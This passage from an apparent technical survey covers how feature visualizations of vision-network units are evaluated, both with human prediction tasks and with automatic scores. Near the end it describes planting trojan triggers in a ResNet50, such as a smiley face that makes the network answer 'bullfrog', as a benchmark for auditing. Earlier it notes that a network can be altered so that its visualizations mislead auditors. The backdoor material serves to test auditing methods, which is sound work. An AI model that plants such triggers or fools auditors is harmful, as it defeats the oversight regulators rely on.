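Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' work on the "car" concept vector fits this advice, because their further probes would have revealed the problem if the image had been misleading.

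Confirming a claim about a hidden unit means predicting its activations on new photographs. If the claim is that the unit detects snouts, the predictions should cover blurred and partly hidden snouts as well as perfect ones, because two units with the same optimized image may respond differently to the imperfect ones.

Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining optimized images with dataset examples, but warn that the combination may not be reliable either. The risk of being misled is greatest for outside auditors, such as regulators, who did not train the network they are inspecting, because someone with access to it can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its accuracy barely changes.

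## Testing whether the images help people predict a unit

If understanding a unit means being able to predict its activations, an experiment can measure how much an optimized image helps people do this. Experimenters show people the image and ask them which new photographs activate the unit.

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed forward prediction, a test in which people see an input and an explanation and guess what a model will do. Studies used it only for a model's final decisions until *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) adapted it for units inside a network.

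### How the task works

For each unit, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the reference images, usually nine that activate the unit very strongly. They are either optimized images or photographs. Most versions add nine images of the same type that activate the unit as little as possible.
2. Choose two other photographs as queries, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one.
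3. Show the references at the sides of the screen and the queries in the middle, and ask which query also activates the unit strongly. People without a technical background can do this if the instructions call the strong references the "favourite images" of a computer program.
4. Record the answer, the person's confidence on a scale from 1 to 3, and the time taken.

Someone who guesses will be right 50 percent of the time. If a person knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is

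$$a = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1.$$

An accuracy of 80 percent therefore corresponds to knowing the answer 60 percent of the time, and an accuracy of 60 percent to knowing it only 20 percent of the time.

As a control, some trials should have no references, because people may be able to guess from the queries alone. The experiment should also include catch trials with an obvious answer, such as a query that is a copy of a reference, to check whether people are paying attention. Online studies also need practice trials, and researchers should set rules for excluding careless participants before collecting data.

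Researchers should draw the units at random, for the reasons given earlier, and from many layers. With 30 answers per unit, a score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the task is better at measuring a network's average than at ranking its units.

The choice of queries affects the result most. Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by activation, then took the high query from around 100th place and the low query from the bottom 20. They made the task easy on purpose to measure the most the images could help.

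### Photographs helped more than optimized images

In their first experiment, ten people who were familiar with convolutional networks answered questions about 45 channels of GoogLeNet. They were right 82 percent of the time with optimized images made by the 2017 method. With photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, they were right 92 percent of the time. Without reference images, they were close to chance. So the optimized images helped, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs, were less confident, and took about 3.7 seconds longer to reach a correct answer.

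A second experiment tested 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, on 80 channels. It also varied the number of reference images and whether people saw the weakly activating ones. The table includes an online repeat that used only some of the original channels, from *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021).

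| Version of the task | Right with optimized images (%) | Right with photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 10 people, nine strong and nine weak references | 82 | 92 |
| Laboratory, 23 people, same layout | 72 | 91 |
| Laboratory, same 23 people, one strong reference | 65 | 73 |
| Online, 260 people, first layout | 65 | 84 |

Photographs led every time, so their advantage is unlikely to be an accident of one small sample. The accuracy for optimized images is much less stable. It fell from 82 to 72 percent between two laboratory experiments with the same layout, while the accuracy for photographs hardly changed. The headline figure of 82 percent is the most favourable of the three results for a full set of references.

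Experts did no better than lay people, although a comparison of 10 people with 13 could easily miss a moderate difference. The result is still useful because it means researchers can recruit participants online.

Hand-picking the channels also made little difference. The researchers, or Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert before them, had chosen nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment because they looked interpretable. People did slightly better on these, but the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the trials that used optimized images with those that used photographs. This suggests that the well-known published images aren't much more informative than the rest, at least for this task.

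Results varied widely between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel in layer 4d, only four of the ten people answered correctly with optimized images, but nine did with photographs. For one in layer 5b, the reverse was true. Ten answers per channel are too few to be sure of either result, but such differences are a reason to look at both kinds of image.

Borowski and colleagues also asked people to rate how well the optimized images for three channels explained photographs that strongly activated those channels. The ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral. After the second experiment, the ratings had improved significantly for only one of the three channels. The researchers said they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer and didn't know how participants had done it.

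### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

Supporters of optimized images argue mainly that optimization isolates causes, and they could reply that choosing between two very different photographs doesn't test this. Someone who mistakes a bird detector for a branch detector will often still choose the right photograph.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore designed a task in which both queries come from the same photograph. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the unit and covered part of each with a plain square 90 pixels wide, about 16 percent of the area. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If a unit responds to a dog's head, for example, covering the head should reduce the activation more than covering the lawn.

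The study used 18 channels of GoogLeNet, 323 online workers and more than 12,000 trials. The main analysis covers 7,350 of these trials, from 250 workers who passed every check and from two of the researchers. Each worker saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine optimized images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four optimized images
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
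- no references

Workers were right 67 percent of the time with optimized images (68 percent in the paper's abstract), 66 to 67 percent with the other three kinds of reference, and 60 percent with no references. Each worker answered 18 main questions, so those who saw references got about one more right. The two researchers, who knew the task well and saw the same images repeatedly, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the workers.

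Simple rules that ignore the references did nearly as well. Choosing the copy that left the main object more visible was right 63 percent of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. Three of the researchers applied the first rule by judging which copy hid more of the main object, and their individual scores averaged 63 percent. Their majority vote was right 70 percent of the time, better than any group of workers.

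These results are poor for every kind of reference, and the task may be part of the reason. A square of fixed size can't neatly remove a thin stripe or a texture that covers the whole photograph. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation, and for many photographs the difference was small. But these problems affected all the groups equally, so people who saw optimized images should still have done better than those who saw photographs if the optimized images isolated causes in a way that people could use. They did no better, and neither did people who saw a mixed set, although combining the two kinds of image is common advice.

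### Larger networks and harder questions

Units in networks larger than GoogLeNet might be easier to understand. These networks have more room to give each concept its own unit, and some of them make decisions more like people do. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested this with the original task, using randomly chosen units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

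Size made no practical difference. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The researchers had decided that a difference of ten percentage points between two networks would matter in practice, and they tested enough units to detect it.

Photographs also helped more than optimized images in all seven networks where the researchers tried both. They made no optimized images for the two vision transformers. They rejected Ghiasi and colleagues' method because it adds large-scale noise, which they thought turned the optimization into a random search. Without this noise, the images were unintelligible.

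The comparison between networks is less fair to optimized images. The researchers found that settings tuned for GoogLeNet worked badly on other networks, so they wrote a procedure to choose settings for each unit. It ran at least 2,500 optimization steps and used the largest diversity weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. This treats all networks alike, but a strong diversity term can add unrelated content, so some of the images might have been more helpful with a weaker one.

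The most important result in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* concerns the difficulty of the queries. In the standard version, the high query ranked around 200th out of more than a million photographs, in the top 0.02 percent. The researchers repeated the experiment with high queries from the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99 percent of photographs do, and matching low queries from the other end of the range. They kept the references as extreme as before.

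Accuracy fell nearly to chance with optimized images and also fell sharply with photographs. With photographs, it kept falling as the researchers moved the queries to the 95th and 85th percentiles; they didn't test optimized images at those levels. Units that were easy in the standard version did not reliably stay easy.

This drop is a serious problem for anyone who uses an optimized image to explain a unit's everyday behaviour, because most of the photographs that activate a unit are far less extreme than its top 200. But the harder test covered only two networks, both versions of ResNet-50, and the drop has more than one possible explanation. The feature might be present but faint, or a moderate activation might have a different cause from an extreme one, as in Zhou and colleagues' tennis example, where people who had seen only balls would have had to recognize an empty court.

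The researchers checked for the second possibility by plotting the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units. Each distribution had one peak and tapered off smoothly, with no second peak for the strongest images, so they concluded that the moderate and extreme queries probably reflect similar behaviour. This evidence is fairly weak. A unit that responds strongly to cats and moderately to cars could easily produce the same shape, because activations vary widely within both groups. Under either explanation, people did not get the information they needed from the references.

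### The collected answers

The researchers released the answers as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability. It has 133,310 responses from more than 1,900 people, covering 767 units. Each response includes the person's choice, confidence rating and reaction time, and the dataset also contains the query and reference images. Only 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks. The researchers published the rest separately, for developing and debugging software. Of these, 10,570 failed only because the person had taken part more than once.

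People's more confident answers were more often correct for almost every network when they saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw optimized images. So people had little sense of when an optimized image had misled them.

The dataset is mainly meant to help researchers develop automatic measures that agree with people's judgments. The project page also lists the aim of training networks to be more interpretable. Researchers want automatic measures because testing with people is expensive. The experiments cost about $12,000, and testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

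### What people can get right without understanding the unit

A participant can sometimes find the right answer by working out what a unit does not respond to. If the weakly activating references are full of corn and one query shows corn, the other query is probably correct, whatever the unit detects. Several participants in Borowski and colleagues' study described doing this.

Colin and colleagues measured the effect in 2026 by replacing the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about what activates the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 percent, but people were still right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

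This complicates comparisons between networks. *Scale Alone* reported about 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines, the order reversed, with ResNet-50 about 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 27 above. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve. It gained 23 of a possible 40 points and ViT-B/32 gained about 27 of a possible 46, which is close to 58 percent in both cases. The safest conclusion is that these results don't show either network to be easier to understand.

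People could also match the colours, scenes or kinds of object in the queries to those in the references, without identifying what matters to the unit. This may favour photographs as references, because the queries are photographs too, and in the standard task the high query comes from just below the references in the same ranking. Such matching is harder with optimized images because they look so different from photographs.

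The covered-photograph task removes much of this advantage because both queries show the same scene. In that task, people did equally well with photographs and optimized images. This fits the idea that resemblance explains part of the photographs' lead in the original task, but doesn't prove it, because the covered-photograph task was so hard that there was little room for a difference to appear.

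Borowski and colleagues defend photographic queries by arguing that explanations mostly have to account for how a network handles natural images. This seems right for someone checking a classifier before using it. It is less convincing for someone who wants to know how a network will treat unfamiliar inputs. One advantage people claim for optimization is that it helps show this.

The optimized reference images activated GoogLeNet's channels about ten times as strongly as the reference photographs did. The researchers tried stopping the optimization early to match the photographs' activation, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

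Even a perfect score would leave a lot unknown, because participants only choose which of two photographs activates the unit more. For example, two units from the last section compute $x^{10}$ and $1-(1-x)^{10}$, where $x$ is how clearly a snout appears. Someone who thinks "more snout, more activation" will answer every question about both units correctly, however close the queries are, but still won't know how differently the units respond to a half-visible snout. To test whether people know this, the experiment would need to have them estimate the size of the activation.

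### Whether single units are the right thing to test

All three studies tested single channels or neurons, and many of these are polysemantic. So a low score could mean either that the reference images are bad or that the unit has no simple description.

The 2024 study by Colin and colleagues, which found that learned directions were easier for people than neurons, also affects the conclusion about scale. People did about equally well on ResNet50 and the older VGG16 when tested with neurons, but did better on ResNet50 with learned directions. The researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons and so has to mix them. If newer networks mix more, a test on single neurons could hide an improvement. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reaches a similar conclusion about neurons in AlexNet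 by comparing them with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most.

Colin and colleagues used only photographs, so their study doesn't show whether optimized images would catch up if the unit were simpler.

### Studies of newer methods and networks

All three studies that compared photographs with optimized images made the optimized ones with versions of the 2017 method, and the newest network for which they made any was ConvNeXt, from 2022. In the MACO and VITAL studies described earlier, people did better with images from newer methods than with 2017-style ones, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that MACO's lead was significant. But these studies compared optimized images with each other, so they don't show whether the newer ones help people as much as photographs do.

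The largest recent study does not settle this either. In the 2026 clicking task described earlier, Colin and colleagues showed people a MACO image together with photographs and heatmaps, so we can't tell how much the MACO image contributed. The task is useful here mainly because people click where they think an SAE feature is active in a single new photograph, instead of choosing between two photographs.

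To score a click, the researchers use an attribution method to make a heatmap of the feature in the new photograph. They find the share $p$ of the map's pixels that have a lower value than the clicked one, and the share $p_\mu$ that fall below the map's average. The score is

$$
s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
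$$

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. If 70 percent of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 85 percent of all pixels scores 0.75.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but this is only approximate. In the same example, clicks spread evenly over the photograph would average 0.4. People don't click evenly either, and may well click on the main object, which was a fairly successful strategy in the covered-photograph task. A group that clicked without seeing any explanation would give a better baseline.

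The study tested six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections without such labels and then used for many purposes. The table shows median scores out of 100.

| Network | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 |
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 |
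| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71.0 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. This result, which used SAE features instead of single neurons, agrees with the 2023 finding that progress in computer vision hasn't made networks easier to understand. A network's accuracy at classifying photographs did not predict its score.

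Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91. People also described these networks' features better in words, so the higher scores are probably not just because small areas are easier to click on. But the correlation comes from only six networks, and *Scale Alone* had found no clear link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people did. *Scale Alone* compared units within a network, while the later analysis compared averages for whole networks, so both results could be right.

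Training may be able to make features easier to interpret. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compared DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a version of DINOv2 adjusted to match people's judgments of similarity. The adjusted network's features were significantly easier to interpret than those of the other two networks.

In another 2026 experiment, Chiaburu and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can predict the size of an activation. They showed participants five photographs that strongly activated an SAE feature, with the activation marked on each patch. Participants then rated the activation of 16 patches in each of ten new photographs as low, medium or high. Five of the ten were random photographs rather than ones that strongly activated the feature. This task is much more like predicting what a unit does in ordinary use, but it is slow. The study began with 21 participants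 and covered only two features, one for bare branches and one for water, which took 25 minutes on average.

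## Measuring quality without human participants

Testing every unit of GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014, with human participants would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, wanted to compare 835 networks with more than 70 million units between them. Their preprint, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, estimates that testing all of these units with people would cost over a billion dollars. The two estimates imply different prices per unit, about $4 and $14, but either is too expensive for 70 million units. Anyone developing a new visualization method also has to try many settings and can't run a human study for each one.

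Automatic measures avoid the cost of human participants by using a calculation instead. These calculations differ a great deal, and so do the images that score well on them.

### Resemblance to photographs and agreement between networks

Fel and colleagues proposed three scores along with MACO and described them as the first attempt to systematically evaluate feature visualization methods. All three apply only to class outputs, because computing them requires knowing what the image is supposed to show.

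The plausibility score measures how far the image's activations in the network's intermediate layers are from those of the nearest photographs of the class, so lower is better. Geirhos and colleagues' path-similarity test makes much the same comparison.

FID compares two sets of images. A separate network, Inception v3, turns each image into a list of numbers. If the lists for the visualizations have mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$, and those for photographs have $\mu_p$ and $\Sigma_p$, then

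$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_v-\mu_p\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_v+\Sigma_p-2(\Sigma_v\Sigma_p)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single number per image, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the visualizations had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the photographs had 0 and 2, the FID would be 9 + 1 = 10.

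The transferability score is the percentage of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class. Fel and colleagues used six other classifiers, including VGG16 and DenseNet.

They compared MACO with the 2017 method and an older one that optimizes pixels directly, making 500 images with each method for each of three networks. They left out methods with a learned prior, because a prior trained on photographs would improve the first two scores. The transferability rows in the table are averages over the six classifiers.

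| | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility distance, MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| Plausibility distance, 2017-style | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Plausibility distance, direct pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID, MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| FID, 2017-style | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| FID, direct pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Transferability, MACO (%) | 81 | 64 | 91 |
| Transferability, 2017-style (%) | 40 | 40 | 38 |

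MACO ranked first throughout, but there was little other agreement between the scores. On ResNetV2, its FID was less than 2 percent better than the 2017 method's, while its transferability was more than twice as high. Of MACO's three sets of images, the ResNetV2 set had the worst FID, yet other classifiers recognized its images most often.

MACO's lead in FID may not come from its main idea, which is to fix the strength of every wave in the image. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops on FlexiViT, its FID rose from 208 to 299, and removing the added noise as well raised it to 325. The 2017 method scored 313 without its random transformations, so by this measure the fixed wave strengths alone did slightly worse than the 2017 method's coordinates.

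Görgün and colleagues later computed FID for both methods on five networks. The 2017 method had a better FID than MACO on three of them, although CLIP recognized MACO's images more often on all five. FID and CLIP recognition differed most clearly on DenseNet121, where DeepInversion had a slightly better FID than VITAL (0.20 versus 0.27), but CLIP recognized only 10 percent of its images, compared with 59 percent of VITAL's. MACO's FID ranged from 1.8 on DenseNet121 to 2,319 on ViT-L-32, so an FID value means little outside a single comparison. Görgün and colleagues say the field still lacks clearly defined metrics.

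Fel and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three scores is sufficient by itself, but argue that together they give a more complete and accurate evaluation. This argument is less convincing because the scores share a weakness. An image does better on all three if it looks like the class.

### How a wrong image can score well

Suppose a classifier's "husky" output depends mainly on snow. A realistic picture of a husky on a lawn would produce activations in the intermediate layers similar to those from husky photographs, it would fit in with a set of natural images, and other classifiers would label it a husky. It would score well on all three measures without showing that the classifier relies on snow. An accurate visualization, with snow and no dog, would score badly.

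An ordinary photograph from the husky category would also score well, and anyone can pick one without looking at the output unit's activation. So a good score is no evidence that the image came from studying the unit.

Transferability can also penalize useful images. It helps screen out patterns that exploit the quirks of a single network, but an auditor may be looking for such a quirk, for instance a cue that one network learned from a flaw in its training data. The other six networks would probably not respond to that cue, so the image that revealed it would lose points.

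Fel and colleagues admit that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well, and that images revealing spurious features might get lower scores. The scores are still useful for detecting images that have collapsed into noise.

### Simulating the participant with image similarity

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel kept the task from the human experiments, in which a participant decides which of two photographs activates a unit more. Their Machine Interpretability Score replaces the participant with a formula:

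1. Rank the ImageNet training photographs by how strongly they activate the unit, and take 200 from each end.
2. Set aside the 20 least extreme photographs from each group as queries, and divide the rest among 20 tasks. Each task then has nine strongly activating references, nine weakly activating ones, and one query of each kind.
3. Compute the similarity between each query and every reference.
4. For each query, subtract its average similarity to the weak references from its average similarity to the strong ones. Call the result $\Delta_+$ for the strong query and $\Delta_-$ for the weak one.
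5. Convert the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, $p = \sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\alpha$ controls how confident the simulated participant is.
6. Average $p$ over the 20 tasks. A score of 0.5 is chance.

The similarity function is DreamSim, which combines several vision models and is designed to match people's judgments of how alike two images are. The researchers fitted only one parameter, $\alpha$. They chose it using 5 percent of the units that people had already tested, and report a value of 0.16. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ must divide the difference rather than multiply it to produce the published scores.

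Suppose the strong query has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the weak query has 0.35 to both. The gap is 0.20 for the strong query and 0 for the weak one, so the difference between the gaps is 0.20. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.25, so the simulated participant is right with a probability of 0.78.

### How well the score matches people

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared the score with the human answers in the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability dataset. The two had a correlation of 0.98 when averaged over each network's units, and 0.80 for individual units. Each unit had only about 30 human answers, so chance would keep even a perfect measure from reaching a correlation much above 0.82 for individual units.

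The result for individual units is more impressive than the result for networks, because a fairly poor measure of units can still rank networks almost perfectly, at least when there are only nine. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with LPIPS, an older similarity function, the correlation fell to 0.50 for units but stayed at 0.98 for networks.

They then used the score to predict how well people would do on units nobody had tested. From these, they selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The top groups had an average score of 0.99, and the bottom groups averaged 0.63 for GoogLeNet and 0.59 for ResNet-50. They gave the usual task to 236 online participants, who did significantly better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones and significantly worse on the low-scoring ones. Accuracy was close to the prediction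 for each group. This is strong evidence that the score predicts how well people do on this task with photographs.

The evidence is weaker for optimized images. The score had a correlation of 0.95 with the human results without retuning, but this again compares averages for whole networks. As the LPIPS results show, such a correlation reveals little about individual units. Developers can't yet rely on the score to tell which of two optimized images better explains a particular unit.

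The score also has the same weakness as the human task, which people can pass by matching colours or scenes. People could ignore such resemblances, but the simulated participant's choices depend entirely on them.

### What the survey of 835 networks found

Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The earlier human study had also found no network easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, but it had not shown this downward trend.

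The trend is real but small. Very few pairs of the 835 networks differ by ten percentage points, the human study's threshold for a practically important difference. Much of the difference between networks seems to come from their least interpretable units. The networks whose units varied most had a separate group of units with scores just above 0.5.

Wider layers tended to score higher, which fits the idea that a network with more units mixes fewer features in each one. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel warn that width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth. Scores also varied with depth, falling over the first fifth of a typical network, rising through most of the rest and dropping again near the end.

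They also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 rounds of training. The score jumped to about 0.93 after the first round, then declined steadily while accuracy improved. The score was well above chance even before training, when the weights were random. A random filter can respond to a particular colour or a simple contrast, and photographs that share a colour are easy to match. A high score therefore means that a unit's top photographs look alike and differ from its bottom ones, which can be true even of an untrained unit.

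The researchers hope that others will train networks to score well on the measure. They warn that this could produce networks that score very well but that people still can't understand, which would be dangerous if anyone trusted a network because of its high score.

### An AI model as the participant

A general AI model can look at the references and reason about them, so it isn't limited to overall similarity. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. They studied SAE features in two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using four photo datasets. NABirds and CUB contain only birds, another contains only cars, and the fourth is ImageNet.

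For each combination of network and collection, they removed features that were almost never active, were active too often, or had more than 20 percent of their activation on backgrounds, then drew 1,000 of the rest at random. They chose five pairs of test photographs for each feature. The photographs in a pair had to be more alike in the network's overall representation than 99 percent of random pairs, but the feature's activation on one could be at most 15 percent of its activation on the other. This makes the test much harder to pass by matching scenes or colours. The photograph with the higher activation only had to be above the 85th percentile, while the standard human task uses the most extreme photographs.

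The researchers were mainly interested in whether a new kind of image would help. They make it by changing a feature's activation inside the network and turning the result back into a picture:

1. Run a photograph that strongly activates the feature through the network as far as the second-to-last layer, and record the feature's activation $z$ at each patch.
2. Pick the patches where the feature is most active, enough to cover 80 percent of its total activation and at least four.
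3. Multiply the activation there by a factor $\gamma$. If $h$ is the patch's list of numbers and $w$ is the feature's direction, the new list is $h' = h + (\gamma-1)\,z\,w$.
4. Run the edited lists through the last layer, then through a decoder trained to reconstruct images from such lists.
5. Show one reconstruction with the feature reduced and one with it increased.

If $z$ is 2, setting $\gamma$ to 0 subtracts $2w$ and removes the feature, while setting $\gamma$ to 4 adds $6w$. For one bird feature, the top photographs left it unclear whether the feature concerned pale tail feathers, the position of the tail or birds in flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail feathers white, which suggests that it concerns their colour.

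The table shows how often GPT-5.6-Terra chose the right photograph, in percent. Low examples are photographs that activate the feature very weakly.

| What the model saw | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top examples | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top examples and reconstructions | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
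| Top and low examples | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

On NABirds with DINOv3, low examples raised the accuracy by 6.7 points and reconstructions by another 1.8. The low examples are the better choice because they help more and, as ordinary photographs, are very easy to find. On ImageNet, reconstructions lowered the accuracy with DINOv3, by 3.3 points when there were no low examples, and the gain of 0.4 points with SigLIP 2 is too small to mean much. Gu and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's broader categories make the stronger photograph easier to identify without reconstructions.

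Each figure comes from 5,000 pairs, so its margin of error is a little over one percentage point. A single gain of one or two points could be luck, but adding reconstructions to the other images raised accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, including all six with birds or cars. However, the set-up can affect accuracy more than the reconstructions do. In two smaller runs on NABirds with DINOv3, each with 200 features, accuracy with top examples alone was 63.4 and 70.6 percent.

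The reconstructions are only moderately reliable. When Gu and colleagues put the edited pictures back through the network, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. The decoder is also a learned prior, so it has the same risks as other learned priors.

Other automatic measures did not reflect the improvement. Some researchers have a model describe a feature in words, then test the description against the active part of the image. They measure either how well the two match according to CLIP, or how much the active region overlaps with the region a detector finds from the words. Gu and colleagues computed both measures for 200 bird features. The CLIP score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 whichever images the description came from, and the overlap hardly changed either, whereas GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy with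 the images themselves rose from 63.4 to 72.9 percent. CLIP may be unable to recognize such fine differences between birds.

Gu and colleagues used an AI model as the participant and report no comparison with humans, so its accuracy of 74.8 percent doesn't show how well a person would do with the same images. The model may know far more about birds than most people, or miss something that they would notice at once. A newer model might also give different results, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. Still, the test is promising because it requires predictions about new photographs. It would work equally well with optimized images as the explanation, though Gu and colleagues did not try this.

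Both simulated tests only check whether the participant puts two photographs in the right order. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* classifies the original human task similarly, as roughly measuring how often a strongly activating image ranks above a weakly activating one. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of text descriptions of units, uses a stricter standard, which is how well an explanation correlates with the unit's activations across all inputs. It criticizes the common practice of asking people whether a description fits a unit's top images, because a description can fit those and still be wrong about other inputs. If a unit responds only to huskies, "dog" fits all its top images but wrongly predicts a response to poodles.

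### Scoring the activation alone

In *IntActEval*, Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) return to the original goal of feature visualization and call a visualization faithful if it activates its target as strongly as possible. They record the activation after each of 250 optimization steps, plot it against the step number and use the area under the curve as the score.

They tested five methods on seven convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. The target was the average activation of the last convolutional layer, so the results don't directly concern single units. Adding random noise at each step gave the best score on five networks, and unconstrained search gave the best score on the other two. Random transformations and penalties on fine detail scored worse, and combining them scored worst.

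The definition of the score nearly guarantees this ranking. A constraint stops the search from doing whatever would raise the activation most, so it will usually lower a score that measures activation. Gathers and colleagues conclude that the networks have learned to treat noise as an important feature. But noise can also come from strides and pooling, or from many tiny changes adding up, as described earlier, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

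Taking the area under the curve also rewards speed. Suppose one search climbs steadily to an activation of 10 in 50 steps and stays there, while another climbs steadily to 12 over all 250. The areas are 2,250 and 1,500, so the first search scores higher, although the second produces the image with the higher activation. People normally look only at the final image, so its activation would be more natural to report.

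Activation is still worth measuring. An image that activates a unit less than ordinary photographs do is a poor example of what activates it most, however clear it looks.

### Would the measures rank the same methods alike?

The table shows how each measure would probably treat three hypothetical candidate images for the earlier example of a "husky" output that depends on snow. The IntActEval entries apply if each image is the end result of a search.

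| | Static, very high activation | Realistic husky on a lawn, low activation | Snow without a dog, high activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility and FID | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Transferability | Probably poor | Good | Poor, unless other networks also use snow |
| IntActEval | Best | Worst | In between |
| Machine Interpretability Score | Poor | Fair, because the top photographs contain huskies | Fair, because they also contain snow |
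| AI model with closely matched pairs | Poor | Poor when only the snow differs | Good |

Only the last test reliably picks out the informative image, and only if the pairs include photographs that separate dogs from snow. Gu and colleagues' rule for choosing pairs makes including such photographs more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

No study has run all these measures on the same images, but the available results show that different kinds of measure can rank two versions of one method in opposite orders. When Fel and colleagues removed components of MACO on FlexiViT, the average class score more than doubled, which would presumably improve the IntActEval score, but the FID got much worse.

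Photographs explain units better than optimized images do, according to both the Machine Interpretability Score and tests with human participants. The networks' average scores were roughly 0.55 to 0.70 with optimized images and mostly higher with photographs. Gathers and colleagues, by contrast, argue that dataset examples are less faithful than optimized images because they can't produce such large activations.

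## Testing the method on problems with a known answer

Researchers can build a real network with a fault similar to the one in the invented example of a "husky" output that depends on snow. They train the network to associate a feature with an unrelated class, then show people visualizations of that class and ask them what the feature is. The planted association is called a trojan or backdoor, and the feature is called the trigger.

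The researchers know the trigger, such as a smiley face that makes the network label any picture containing it as a bullfrog, so they can mark people's answers right or wrong. In other tests of class outputs, people can succeed just by recognizing the class, but nobody could guess the smiley face from the word "bullfrog".

Nguyen and colleagues' network with the wrong colour order and Pennisi and colleagues' deliberately biased age classifier were small tests of this kind. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*.

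### Twelve planted triggers

Twelve trojans were planted in a ResNet50 by altering a small part of its training data and training it further. The trojans used three kinds of trigger, with four of each.

| Kind of trigger | How they planted it | Example | How often it works (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Paste a small picture into 1 in 3,000 photographs and change the label | Smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98 |
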